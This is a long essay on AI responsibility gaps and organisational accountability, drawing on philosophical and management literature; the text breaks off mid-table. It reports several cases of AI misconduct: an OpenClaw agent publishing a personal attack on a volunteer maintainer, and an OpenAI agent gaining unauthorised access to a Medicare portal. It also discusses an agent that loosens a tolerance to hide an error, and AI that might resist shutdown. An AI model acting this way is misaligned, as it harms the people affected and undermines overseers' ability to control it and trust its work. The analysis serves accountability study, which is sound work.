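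## Whether unpredictable behaviour leaves nobody responsible

An organisation can ask all the right people what might go wrong, take every affordable precaution they suggest, and still harm someone in a way none of them imagined. If people deserve blame only for what they could have foreseen and controlled, perhaps nobody is to blame for that harm. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) named this problem and argued that machines which learn would make it increasingly common.

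### Matthias's argument

According to Matthias, the manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by describing in the manual how the machine will behave. The owner of a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, since nobody expects a candle to do that. Sometimes nobody is responsible. For example, a technician who steers a Mars rover from Earth is not to blame if it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, because radio signals take 20 minutes to reach Mars.

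Now suppose the rover steers itself and learns on Mars which kinds of ground are hard to cross. It too falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias's argument can be set out like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
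2. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can foresee what it will do in a particular case.
3. They do not have enough control over it either, because it often acts too fast, or on too much information, for a person to supervise it.
4. Nobody else is in a better position than they are.
5. So it is unfair to blame anybody for what the machine does.

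Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, because simpler ones could not do the same work. Society would therefore have to change its moral practices and laws.

Matthias's rover keeps learning, unlike many current AI models, but his argument depends only on people being unable to foresee and control what a machine does. AI agents that keep a memory of past work are closer to his examples.

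### Choosing to use something nobody can foresee

People can be to blame for taking a risk even if they could not foresee the result. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle, knows that she cannot predict what it will do, and sends it out without trying to make it safer. It injures bystanders. The vehicle's unpredictability does not excuse her and, if anything, gave her a reason to take more care.

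In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the manager of a car company can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could adequately predict or explain its behaviour. They say the same of the head of the agency that allowed it. They think the case against the developers is weaker, because developers have less power over such decisions.

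Matthias partly anticipated this objection. In one of his examples, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. He is right, because a bad decision to sell the lift would have been just as bad if nobody had missed a meeting. However, the decision to sell or use a machine is usually what an organisation most needs to answer for.

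A better reply is that some people deploy unpredictable systems carefully and for good reasons. Suppose a hospital's doctors would miss 60 cases among 2,000 patients with lung cancer, and an AI tool would miss 20. The hospital has good reason to use the tool. But the tool's 20 missed cases may include a few that a doctor would have caught, and those patients are worse off because of a reasonable decision. The objection about risk-taking therefore makes the responsibility gap much smaller but doesn't close it.

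Matthias also argues that statistics cannot settle who is responsible for a particular error, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly does not rule that error out. He is right that the hospital cannot predict from a failure rate which patient the tool will fail. But the rate does help the hospital decide whether to use the tool and how many of its results to check, and people can fairly blame the hospital if it decides badly.

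### Managers answer for staff they cannot predict

Managers cannot foresee everything their staff will do, yet we expect them to answer for it. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, describes several attempts to reject the idea that responsibility requires control. Santoro and colleagues point out that people already have ways of assigning responsibility without control. Johnson gives the example of strict liability, under which a firm may have to pay for harm even if it was not at fault. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that engineers have a professional duty to answer for dangerous products, whether or not they can control them.

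A defender of Matthias can reply that people can have to explain a harm or compensate for it without being to blame. Suppose a nurse ignores his training and gives a patient the wrong drug. The ward manager will have to explain what happened, and the hospital may have to compensate the patient. But if the manager trained and supervised the nurse properly, most people would blame the nurse. If an AI agent had chosen the drug, the manager would still have to explain what happened, but there would be no nurse to blame.

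The comparison with staff shows that a manager can be accountable for behaviour she could not control, but not that she deserves blame for it. Königs also separates blame from a moral duty to compensate, and suggests that it may be fair to make people pay for harm they have caused even if they are not to blame.

Another possibility is to blame the AI agent itself. Johnson discusses Hellström's view that people will become more willing to hold robots responsible as robots learn from praise and blame. She objects that his argument depends on how people tend to treat machines, which does not justify blaming the machines. An organisation can correct or withdraw a faulty agent without deciding that the agent is to blame.

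### Is there really a distinct gap?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides the responses to Matthias into three groups: those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them but are not very concerned, and those who are concerned. Johnson is among the doubters. She argues that a gap could arise only if people made two separate decisions: to accept machines that nobody can understand or control, and to accept that nobody answers for what those machines do. The technology does not force them to make the second decision.

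Johnson also hoped that developers would instead build robots that support human decisions rather than replace them. That looks less likely now that organisations let AI agents complete long tasks alone, but her point about the two decisions still holds. For example, a hospital can appoint someone to answer for what its AI agent does, even if it cannot foresee what that will be.

However, Johnson says the responsibility at issue is accountability, whereas Matthias is mainly concerned with whether blame would be just. Matthias could agree that a hospital should appoint someone and still think it unfair to blame that person. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* raises the related question of whether people could take responsibility for harm by AI simply by saying so. Saying so could plausibly create a duty to explain and compensate, much as a promise creates a duty to keep it. It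 is harder to see how saying so could make someone who did nothing wrong deserve blame.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He therefore disagrees with both the pessimists who want to stop using such systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. Königs more cautiously accepts that gaps may exist, but asks those who believe in them to say exactly when they occur. By his definition, a gap exists only if a system's autonomy is the reason nobody deserves blame for what it did. Since autonomy doesn't excuse people who were careless or malicious, a gap can occur only when everyone took proper care, and it is then unclear what the autonomy excuses.

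The careful hospital might be an example if its tool missed a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen. The patient could have blamed a radiologist who missed it through carelessness, but has nobody to blame for the tool's mistake. Königs discusses a definition by Himmelreich that would count this as a gap, because a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. He objects that this depends on which human we imagine, since a radiologist might also miss the tumour for an excusable reason. This is a fair objection to the definition, but some mistakes are so obvious that it is hard to imagine a good excuse for them. These cases seem to me the best evidence for a distinct gap, though they are a much narrower class than Matthias had in mind.

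### Whether a gap would matter

The most common worry is that organisations will become careless if nobody can fairly blame them. Königs replies that a responsibility gap occurs only when people have taken care, so it gives them no reason to be less careful. This argument works if outsiders can tell a careful organisation from one that avoided finding out about its risks.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that respect for people killed in war, even our enemies, requires someone to be responsible for their deaths, and he therefore opposes autonomous weapons. Königs answers that we can show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments, and that using a weapon that killed fewer civilians might show more respect. Similarly, a patient harmed by a hospital's AI tool might care more about an honest explanation and better treatment than about having someone to blame.

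Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that it makes no sense to accept a responsibility gap without being troubled by it, just as it makes no sense to talk about a calamity that bothers nobody. This is a good point about wording, but Königs could stop calling these cases gaps, and we would still need to know whether anything bad follows when nobody is responsible for a harm.

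More recent work has questioned the concept of a responsibility gap. Kiener (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) considers gaps created by organisations as well as machines, and proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

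Knowledge and control are worth considering separately when an organisation uses AI agents, because different people may have them. Suppose a hospital's agent merges the records of two patients with the same name. A receptionist had noticed the agent making similar mistakes but could not switch it off. The IT manager could have switched it off but had not heard about the mistakes. Each of them may have an excuse, even though the hospital had both the knowledge and the control it needed to prevent the harm. The problem here is that the receptionist's knowledge did not reach the IT manager, not that the agent was unpredictable, and the hospital could solve it by giving the receptionist a way to report mistakes.

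### Four gaps in one hospital

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think philosophers have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility and say there can be a gap in each. Culpability means deserving blame for wrongdoing. Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's actions to others, and public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a public forum. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals.

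Suppose a public hospital uses an AI tool to examine chest scans, and radiologists look only at the scans it flags. The tool clears a patient who has a small tumour next to an old tuberculosis scar. Nobody had foreseen that a scar could make the tool miss a tumour, and the patient gets the diagnosis eight months late.

| Kind of responsibility | What the patient might ask | What would open a gap |
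|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Does anyone deserve blame for the missed tumour? | Unpredictability, if the hospital and the supplier took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Can my doctor tell me why the tool cleared my scan? | Opacity, since the doctor cannot see what the tool based its result on |
| Public accountability | Can the hospital justify using the tool to the health regulator? | Secrecy, if the supplier will not disclose how it tested the tool |
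| Active responsibility | Was anyone looking for mistakes like this? | Unclear duties, poor training or a lack of motivation |

Unpredictability directly creates only the gap in culpability. Even if the hospital did not foresee the mistake, it can still explain to the regulator why it bought the tool, what it tested and how it was checking the results. The doctor's difficulty would remain even if the hospital had predicted the mistake. Unpredictability also makes the duty to look for mistakes more important.

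Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that gaps in culpability existed before AI. Large bureaucracies can produce them because so many people contribute to each outcome. Learning systems make the problem worse, and better explanations of AI would not solve it, because an explanation may come too late for anyone to prevent the harm.

Whether the hospital took reasonable care depends on who sets the standard. Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even when everyone took proper precautions. They argue that society can accept some harm for which nobody is to blame if a system reduces the overall risk, treats each person fairly and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some such harm is acceptable, but they worry that engineers would end up deciding what is feasible, and so whether engineers are to blame. They note that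 courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions in medical negligence cases, because a profession's standards may reflect its own interests.

This criticism applies well to the hospital. Its radiologists might consider the tool's error rate acceptable, while patients with scarred lungs might have asked for a separate check if anyone had told them about the risk. However, consulting more people would not settle every case, because they could all agree on a sensible standard, the hospital could meet it, and the tool could still miss the tumour.

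### A duty to watch and repair

If some surprises will always remain, it makes sense to ask what people should do about them as well as whom to blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes, assigning responsibility after a failure becomes harder as systems become more complex. But a duty to look for failures and repair the damage, such as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's active responsibility, does not depend on finding a culprit.

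People can fall short of their duty to prevent harm from the systems they work with in two ways. Some do not recognise the duty, like an IT manager who believes that her job is to provide convenient products and that any harm to users' privacy is somebody else's concern. Others recognise it but cannot fulfil it, like soldiers who know the law of war but have had too little training with an AI weapon, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors to misuse it. Besides writing a policy, a manager therefore has to make sure that the people who watch a system have the time and skill to do it, and that someone can stop the system when they find a problem.

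Random rechecks can miss a weakness that affects only a few cases. Suppose the hospital's tool clears 20,000 scans a year and misses 40 tumours among them. If radiologists recheck a random 5 per cent of the cleared scans, they have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of the missed tumours. But if only ten of the 40 were next to scars, the chance of including at least one of those is about 40 per cent, so the hospital could easily go a year without finding this weakness. It would have a better chance if it also reviewed the old scans of patients who were later diagnosed with cancer.

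Once the hospital discovers the weakness, its duties become more definite. It should tell the patient what happened, recheck the scans of other patients with scars, and send such scans to a radiologist in future. It has these duties even if nobody was at fault, but managers who did nothing would be at fault for the next tumour missed in this way.

If organisations have a duty to monitor their AI systems, people can also criticise one that neglects this duty before it harms anyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that legal liability often has no effect on risky behaviour that has not caused provable harm. A hospital that never rechecks its AI tool's results is failing in its duty even if no one has been harmed so far.

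Managers cannot search for every conceivable failure, so the duty needs some limit. It seems fair to judge managers by whether they made a reasonable effort to look for failures, given how much harm the system could do and how easily they could have checked.

### Responsibility as a story

In *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age* (*MIS Quarterly*), De Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and colleagues propose a more radical change. They argue that the traditional idea of responsibility assumes that one person intends something, does it, and causes a result nearby and soon afterwards. With digital technology, results often don't follow so directly. For example, a harmless post on social media can reappear years later in another context and cause trouble its author never intended.

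On one account, which draws on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, people establish who is responsible by connecting events into a story. The story can include things that nobody did, such as a check that a hospital never carried out, and people can revise it later. For example, bankers presented bundles of risky mortgages as an innovation before the financial crisis, but the same deals looked irresponsible afterwards.

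De Vaujany and colleagues distinguish three ways in which people become responsible:

- Others attribute responsibility to them for something in the past, as a court does.
- The way a system works makes them responsible by giving them a role. Plagiarism software only looks for matching text, but teachers who receive its reports become responsible for catching cheats.
- They take responsibility themselves, by accepting that what they did or failed to do affects other people, and deciding to act differently.

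Suppose a hospital changes its system so that a radiologist sees every scan, along with an AI tool's result and a button marked "disagree". If she has only ten seconds for each scan, the hospital has made her responsible for mistakes she has little chance of catching. Before introducing such a system, a manager should ask whom it will make responsible and whether that person will have the time and authority to do the job.

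MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* advises leaders to reconstruct the whole story of a failure, distribute "ownership, not blame", and make such reflection routine. It gives the example of Google, which publicly explained how it had tuned its Gemini model badly after the model produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024. The article suggests that a fuller account might also have covered the pressure to launch quickly and the incentives that discouraged careful testing.

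The article's other main example is Boeing, which dismissed its chief executive after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Quality and safety problems continued, and in 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight. This is good evidence that replacing one person was not enough, but it doesn't show that Boeing was wrong to replace him, since it could have done that and also improved its factories.

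The narrative account suits unpredictable systems because people can tell the story after a surprise, even if nobody foresaw it. But it does not answer Matthias's argument. De Vaujany and colleagues say that they did not aim to identify who is responsible for what, or to provide rules. They argue that an earlier narrative theory risks diluting responsibility and does not explain how to distribute it in practice, but their own theory seems open to the same criticism. A story about the missed tumour could include the scar, the supplier's training data and the hospital's budget without establishing whether anyone deserves blame.

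Sharing responsibility widely can also let guilty people escape blame. A review that asked how everyone at Uber had contributed to the fatal crash in Arizona might have been informative, but it could have made the decision to remove the second operator look like one small contribution among hundreds. *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* acknowledges this danger, particularly when leaders control the story, and says that the method should never replace legal and ethical standards.

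Kiener's idea of abundance suggests a partial answer, which is that one person's blame does not shrink because others are also to blame. If three managers each knew that a tool was missing tumours and each could have stopped it, all three may be fully to blame. A review can therefore include many people without excusing any of them, as long as it records what each person knew, decided and had the power to change. It would be safer still if the people who made the most important decisions did not write the review.

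## How organisations spread, shift and lose accountability

It is often hard to get an organisation to explain what its AI system did. The way the organisation divides work, information and authority is usually a bigger obstacle than the system's behaviour.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability. People attribute harm to bugs and treat the bugs as nobody's fault, they blame a convenient target such as the computer, and firms profit from owning software while refusing liability for what it does. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) note that later researchers have mostly treated these barriers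 as problems that better standards and audits could remove.

Suppose the benefits office wrongly stops a woman's payments. A data team had merged two people's records, the supplier had not tested its model on merged records, a manager had allowed payments to stop automatically when scores were high, and a caseworker had skipped a check because of a backlog. If any one of them had acted differently, the woman would have been paid, so each can truthfully say that the mistake would not have happened without the others. But each could also have prevented it, which counts against them.

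The woman may not be able to find out who did what, a problem that good records would solve. But even with perfect records, she may find four minor lapses, none of which seems bad enough to deserve the blame for two months without money. The office can make someone accountable without first settling who is to blame. It can decide in advance that one named manager must explain every wrongly stopped payment and will have the authority to put it right. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly rate the spread of accountability within a single organisation as one of the easier problems to fix.

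Beckers and Teubner argue in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* that people and algorithms sometimes work together so closely that nobody can attribute the result to individuals, and that we should then view the whole association as a collective actor. This approach adds little in the benefits office, which is already a single body that can answer for its staff and software. It might help where the people and the software belong to different organisations, though somebody would still have to speak for the collective and pay any compensation.

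### Supply chains that separate knowledge from power

No single manager is in charge of a supply chain. An employer can stop using a hiring system but usually cannot see how it works. If a rejected applicant complains, the employer may say that the vendor designed the ranking, the vendor may say that the employer chose the cut-off, and both may be right. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see along its own chain.

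One machine-learning engineer told Nguyen and colleagues that AI developers might reason like Boeing blaming a supplier: "I am just using someone else's component." A researcher who studies online platforms said that large platforms set the rules for what counts as a breach of their own contracts. A small deployer that wants more information from a dominant model provider may have no way to insist on it.

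AI agents can lengthen the chain while they work by starting other agents to do part of a task. If an office carefully listed its suppliers at launch, that list might no longer cover everything that contributed to a decision.

### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

When a system with many contributors fails, its operator is often the easiest person to identify. Elish, who studied the sepsis alarm at Duke, calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the firm behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who were blamed for its crash.

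An organisation can shift too much blame onto an operator even when the operator is partly at fault. Uber's safety driver was distracted, but Uber had chosen to rely on her alone. A fair test is to compare a person's share of the blame with the share of control they had. Nguyen and colleagues describe an extreme case of this mismatch, "nominal responsibility", in which someone is formally responsible for a system but has no authority to intervene.

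At other times nobody is blamed. The writer Dan Davies calls an arrangement with this effect an accountability sink. Nguyen and colleagues give dense bureaucracies and black-box algorithms as examples. The woman whose payments stopped might phone the office and speak to a clerk who cannot see why the model flagged her and is not allowed to overrule it. The clerk might then refer her to a web form that sends an automatic reply. Everyone she dealt with would be following the rules, but she would never reach anyone who could change them.

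Limiting what a clerk can do is sometimes justified because it stops clerks from doing favours for their friends. It becomes an accountability sink when people cannot go past the clerk to someone who can reconsider the decision or the rule.

Some organisations may prefer accountability to be unclear. Vesa and Tienari (2022) use the term "rationalised unaccountability" for an ideology that presents AI as objective and free of human influence, so that the people who chose to use it escape the consequences. Nguyen and colleagues coded 27 passages about this ideology in academic papers, but only four in interviews with people who work on AI. Practitioners may be so used to it that they no longer notice it, or scholars may overestimate how common it is.

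### Taking a decision without answering for it

*Algorithmic responsibility without accountability* (Besio, Fedtke and colleagues, 2025) explains some of this with a distinction between responsibility and accountability taken from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In this sense, taking responsibility means absorbing uncertainty for an organisation by turning messy evidence into a conclusion that colleagues can act on. An investigator does this by reading 40 pages of bank statements and reporting "probably fraud", and a fraud model does it by reporting a score of 87. The paper concludes that algorithms can therefore take responsibility, but that nobody can hold them accountable for errors.

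This seems paradoxical only if responsibility means deserving blame. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* uses "responsibility" in roughly that sense, for everyday practices of praise and blame, and reserves "accountability" for organised systems of rules that reward or punish conduct.

Luhmann's distinction helps explain why AI makes accountability so contentious inside organisations. When the investigator reached the conclusion, her manager could ask her about it and discipline her if she had been careless. When a model produces the conclusion, the manager has to choose somebody else to answer for it, and anyone chosen can object that they did not decide anything. The Danish software engineers who worried about whether they could stand behind Claude's code were in this position, because they were still accountable for the product even though the tool had done much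 of the thinking.

Besio and colleagues argue that such mismatches can especially affect trust within an organisation and its ability to innovate. Caseworkers who take the blame for scores they did not produce will probably trust their managers less, and may avoid the next tool they are offered.

### Can accountability be impossible?

Nguyen and colleagues make the stronger claim that accountability is "conceptually unachievable regardless of effort" under some combinations of people, systems and institutions. They compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because the position exists only under rules that create it and give it to someone able to fill it. Similarly, someone can be held accountable only if an institution gives them that role and they can perform it. If an arrangement contains no such actor, a forum has nobody to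 question. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability".

To find the conditions that produce it, the researchers searched an academic database in March 2026 and narrowed 472 results, plus papers found through citations, to 15. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a sociotechnical one. The researchers sorted 315 passages from the papers and 248 from the interviews into 20 themes, which they grouped into nine categories. The table applies the categories to the benefits office.

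| Category | Themes | What it could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | 4 | The office, its supplier and the model provider each answer for only part of the system |
| Sanction incapacity | 3 | No court can fine or imprison the fraud model |
| Regulatory gap | 2 | The law is unclear, or staff have never heard of the standards that apply to them |
| Systemic ambiguity | 2 | Nobody can say why the model flagged a claim, or trace the error to its source |
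| Moral incapacity | 1 | The model cannot feel remorse or understand a punishment |
| Temporal rationalisation | 2 | The model works too fast to check, or the people who understood it have left |
| Accountability displacement | 4 | Managers blame the model, or a caseworker who had no power to stop it |
| Ideological rationalisation | 1 | Executives describe the model as too complex for anyone to govern |
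| Economic-driven prioritisation | 1 | The office drops its checks to save money |

Twenty passages in the interviews described people who build or run AI systems without knowing about the professional standards and guidelines for their work, a problem the papers had missed. A new standard would not help them unless somebody told them about it.

The researchers also found eight ways in which one category feeds another. For example, a firm that keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons makes its system harder to understand, which makes it harder to supervise. They kept a connection only if at least three passages described one condition as causing, enabling or strengthening another.

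These connections are beliefs held by scholars and practitioners, since nobody observed accountability failing in a real organisation at this stage. The database search may also have biased the results. It looked for papers containing words that begin with "unaccountab", so it was likely to find scholars who already thought accountability was failing.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

To test their framework, Nguyen and colleagues turned each of its 20 themes into a question and applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. A volunteer maintainer rejected the change, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent's accounts used a human-sounding identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the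 person who ran it. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions. Hundreds of people had contributed to the software, its licence disclaimed all liability, and no one had a central switch to turn the agents off. The researchers did not detect commercial pressure, talk of AI being ungovernable, or people deferring to the system's judgement. No one could defer to the system because its design removed people from the decision.

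A score of 17 out of 20 is high, but some of the questions would count against any AI system. One is whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person who could bear accountability, and another is whether it can understand or experience consequences. Nguyen and colleagues think the answer to both is no for every AI system. A hospital's scanning tool would therefore fail both questions even if the hospital had a named manager, full records and a regulator who inspected it every month. They also acknowledge they chose the most autonomous agent with public documentation, so a high score was to be expected.

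The case does show how fast an arrangement can leave a victim with nobody to question. The attack appeared before any person could have intervened, and the only visible culprit was software. The software had an operator, but the operator was hidden. If OpenClaw users had to register their agents, a forum could have known on the first day whom to ask.

### What "regardless of effort" means

That possibility raises a problem for the claim that accountability can be unachievable regardless of effort. Nguyen and colleagues themselves qualify the claim, saying that no effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement persists and that arrangements differ in how deeply they would have to change. The supplementary ratings of their 20 themes show how much this qualification matters.

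| What accountability would require | Themes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that already exist | 3 | Naming one person in an organisation who must answer |
| Existing measures for some cases, new arrangements for others | 3 | Stopping firms from deflecting blame through design choices or terms of service |
| New arrangements, such as different laws or incentives | 10 | Settling which firm in a supply chain must answer |
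| New arrangements for some cases, impossible in others | 1 | Fixing unclear or missing regulation |
| Nothing could achieve it | 3 | Making an AI system experience punishment |

Only three themes are outright impossible to fix, and all three concern holding the AI system itself accountable. Under Bovens's definition, the system could never be the accountable party. A tribunal can still question the agency that uses a fraud model, even though the model cannot feel remorse.

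In their mixed rating for regulation, Nguyen and colleagues count accountability as conceptually unachievable where no applicable law exists yet, although a parliament could pass one. So whether accountability is "impossible" depends on what we hold fixed. If we treat the lack of a law as part of the arrangement, accountability is impossible by definition until the arrangement changes, but we learn little about how hard it would be to change.

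People working under a bad arrangement often respond to a failure by trying harder within it, for instance by asking the caseworker to check more carefully or adding pages to the audit. This won't help if the caseworker cannot overrule the model or the auditor cannot see the supplier's tests. Fixing those problems requires somebody to change the contract, the job description or the law.

The people able to make those changes may benefit from leaving things as they are. A forum can then ask them to justify the arrangement, even if it cannot establish who caused a particular harm. For example, an executive who signs a contract giving the office no access to test results has made an ordinary human decision and can explain it to a tribunal.

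### Consequences that never reach the agent

A caseworker tempted to ignore a warning knows she could lose her job over it, and that knowledge influences her decision. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that nothing comparable influences an AI agent. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but it has no career or reputation to protect. The agent chooses the action, but the consequences fall on the people and firms around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

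The main example is an agent told to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could loosen a numerical tolerance, which would let the simulation finish but hide the error the scientists needed to know about. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk discipline. If its task rewarded finishing strongly enough, the agent might loosen the tolerance even after predicting that this would hide a problem.

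DeBardeleben wants a firm's accountability to show beforehand in how it sets up an AI agent, for example by having someone or something else approve risky changes. An alternative is to rely only on the deploying firm's liability. Nobody tries to make an autopilot or a medical device accountable, because the firms that make and use them can answer for them. DeBardeleben accepts much of this argument and does not want to move blame from the firm to the software. But liability mostly applies after the damage, so it determines who pays for the ruined simulation, not what would have stopped the agent from ruining it.

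The reply is stronger than this suggests, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to install such checks. The engineer who decides what an agent may change does have a career to protect. Deterrence can therefore work indirectly, through the firm and the engineer, before the agent acts.

Holding a firm liable for the damage its AI agents do may in principle be enough to make it take precautions, but only if people outside the firm can discover what the agents did. Suppose a check costs a firm £200,000 a year, and without it the firm's agents would do £1 million of damage to other people. If the firm is sure to pay for all the damage, the check is worth buying. If victims can trace only a tenth of the damage to the firm, its expected bill is £100,000, and it saves money by doing without the check.

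DeBardeleben also considers giving AI systems something to lose, so that penalties would deter them directly. Such a system might resist being switched off, or hide its mistakes as some employees do when they fear punishment. The overall argument is conceptual and includes no measurement of how much the fear of consequences improves people's decisions. If the effect is small, a well-trained agent could be safer than an accountable employee. DeBardeleben allows that many AI systems will outperform people at many tasks, but a good record would not settle what happens when the agent gets something wrong.

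### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

It was unusually clear who had to answer for the agent. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company was using the agent internally for training and evaluation, so it was both developer and deployer, with no supplier or customer between it and the agent. The timing was much less satisfactory. The table uses Australian dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, and from the magazine's report of a hearing.

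| Date | What happened | Who could have explained what, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal | Nobody yet, as far as the record shows |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | OpenAI could have warned Services Australia |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI had begun to explain, but nobody had read the email |
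| 11 September | Services Australia found the email in a daily check | The agency could have alerted the rest of government |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a weakness | The agency could have told ministers what it had verified |
| 6 October | OpenAI answered questions from a parliamentary committee | OpenAI explained itself in public to a forum that could judge it |

Before August, the main question about OpenAI's responsibility was whether it was monitoring its agents closely enough. It found the incident only by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. From 12 August it had a more definite duty, because it knew something that Services Australia needed to know to protect the portal, but it waited at least 29 days to tell the agency.

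Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Waiting had some merit, since a hasty account may be wrong, but the company could have given a short warning before it had a complete account. Kwon accepted that sharing partial information would have been better, and that the company should have told those affected much sooner.

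The government also had delays to explain. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, adds that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for a novel incident of this kind.

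That review was less independent than the parliamentary committee. Services Australia, whose own conduct was in question, was among the agencies that took part in the review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The emails and messages became public only after a senator asked for them.

In announcing the Medicare case, the prime minister called the culprit "a rogue AI agent". DeBardeleben objects to similar language about a separate break-in by an OpenAI agent in July, because it directs attention to the software's character and away from the people who set its task and limits. The phrase did little to protect OpenAI, which apologised in its own name and sent an executive from the United States to answer questions. OpenAI was large, identifiable and keen to keep working in Australia, whereas the volunteer whom the OpenClaw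 agent attacked had no such firm to hold to account.

Still, Australia depended heavily on OpenAI choosing to disclose the breach. Kwon agreed that it "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. The review recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time, and the government accepted its recommendations on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also planned a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

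Such a law would turn a voluntary disclosure into an obligation, which is the kind of change Nguyen and colleagues think many of their conditions require. But a company can report only what it has noticed, so a reporting deadline needs to come with a duty to search for breaches. OpenAI found the breach because it searched its old records, and by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching for others.

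## Control over systems whose behaviour cannot be fully foreseen

The benefits office cannot know in advance every claim its fraud model will get wrong. It can still decide which claims the model handles, how much harm a wrong score can do, and how soon staff find out about mistakes. This kind of control depends less on predicting each output than on limiting unexpected errors, reducing the harm from those that still occur, and learning from them.

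Control also requires somebody to exercise it. *Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) offers a theory of who that should be. In this theory, people control a situation when they understand what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. An unpredictable system therefore reduces everyone's control, including its builders'.

### Matching accountability to control

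According to the theory, control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so, and risks grow when different people hold them. Some people have to answer for a system they cannot control, like the Boeing 737 MAX pilots who could not override its faulty software. Others control a system but never have to answer for it, so they can put their own interests first. The two problems often occur together because people in control can pass accountability to someone who has no control, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

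Research on ordinary jobs gives the idea some support. Grote and colleagues cite studies in which accountability caused less stress for people who had more say over their own work. In other studies, accountability reduced biases in people's decisions only if they understood those biases.

In this theory, who should be responsible for an AI system depends on its "autonomous adaptivity", roughly how far it learns and acts without human direction. The table shows the proposed allocation of responsibility for the outcomes of using a system.

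| Adaptivity | Who has control | Who should be accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low: programmed rules, or a small trained model | Users, if they can understand the system and make the final decision | Users |
| Medium: a large trained model that no longer learns | Developers in part, by setting the conditions of use. Users in part at best | Developers |
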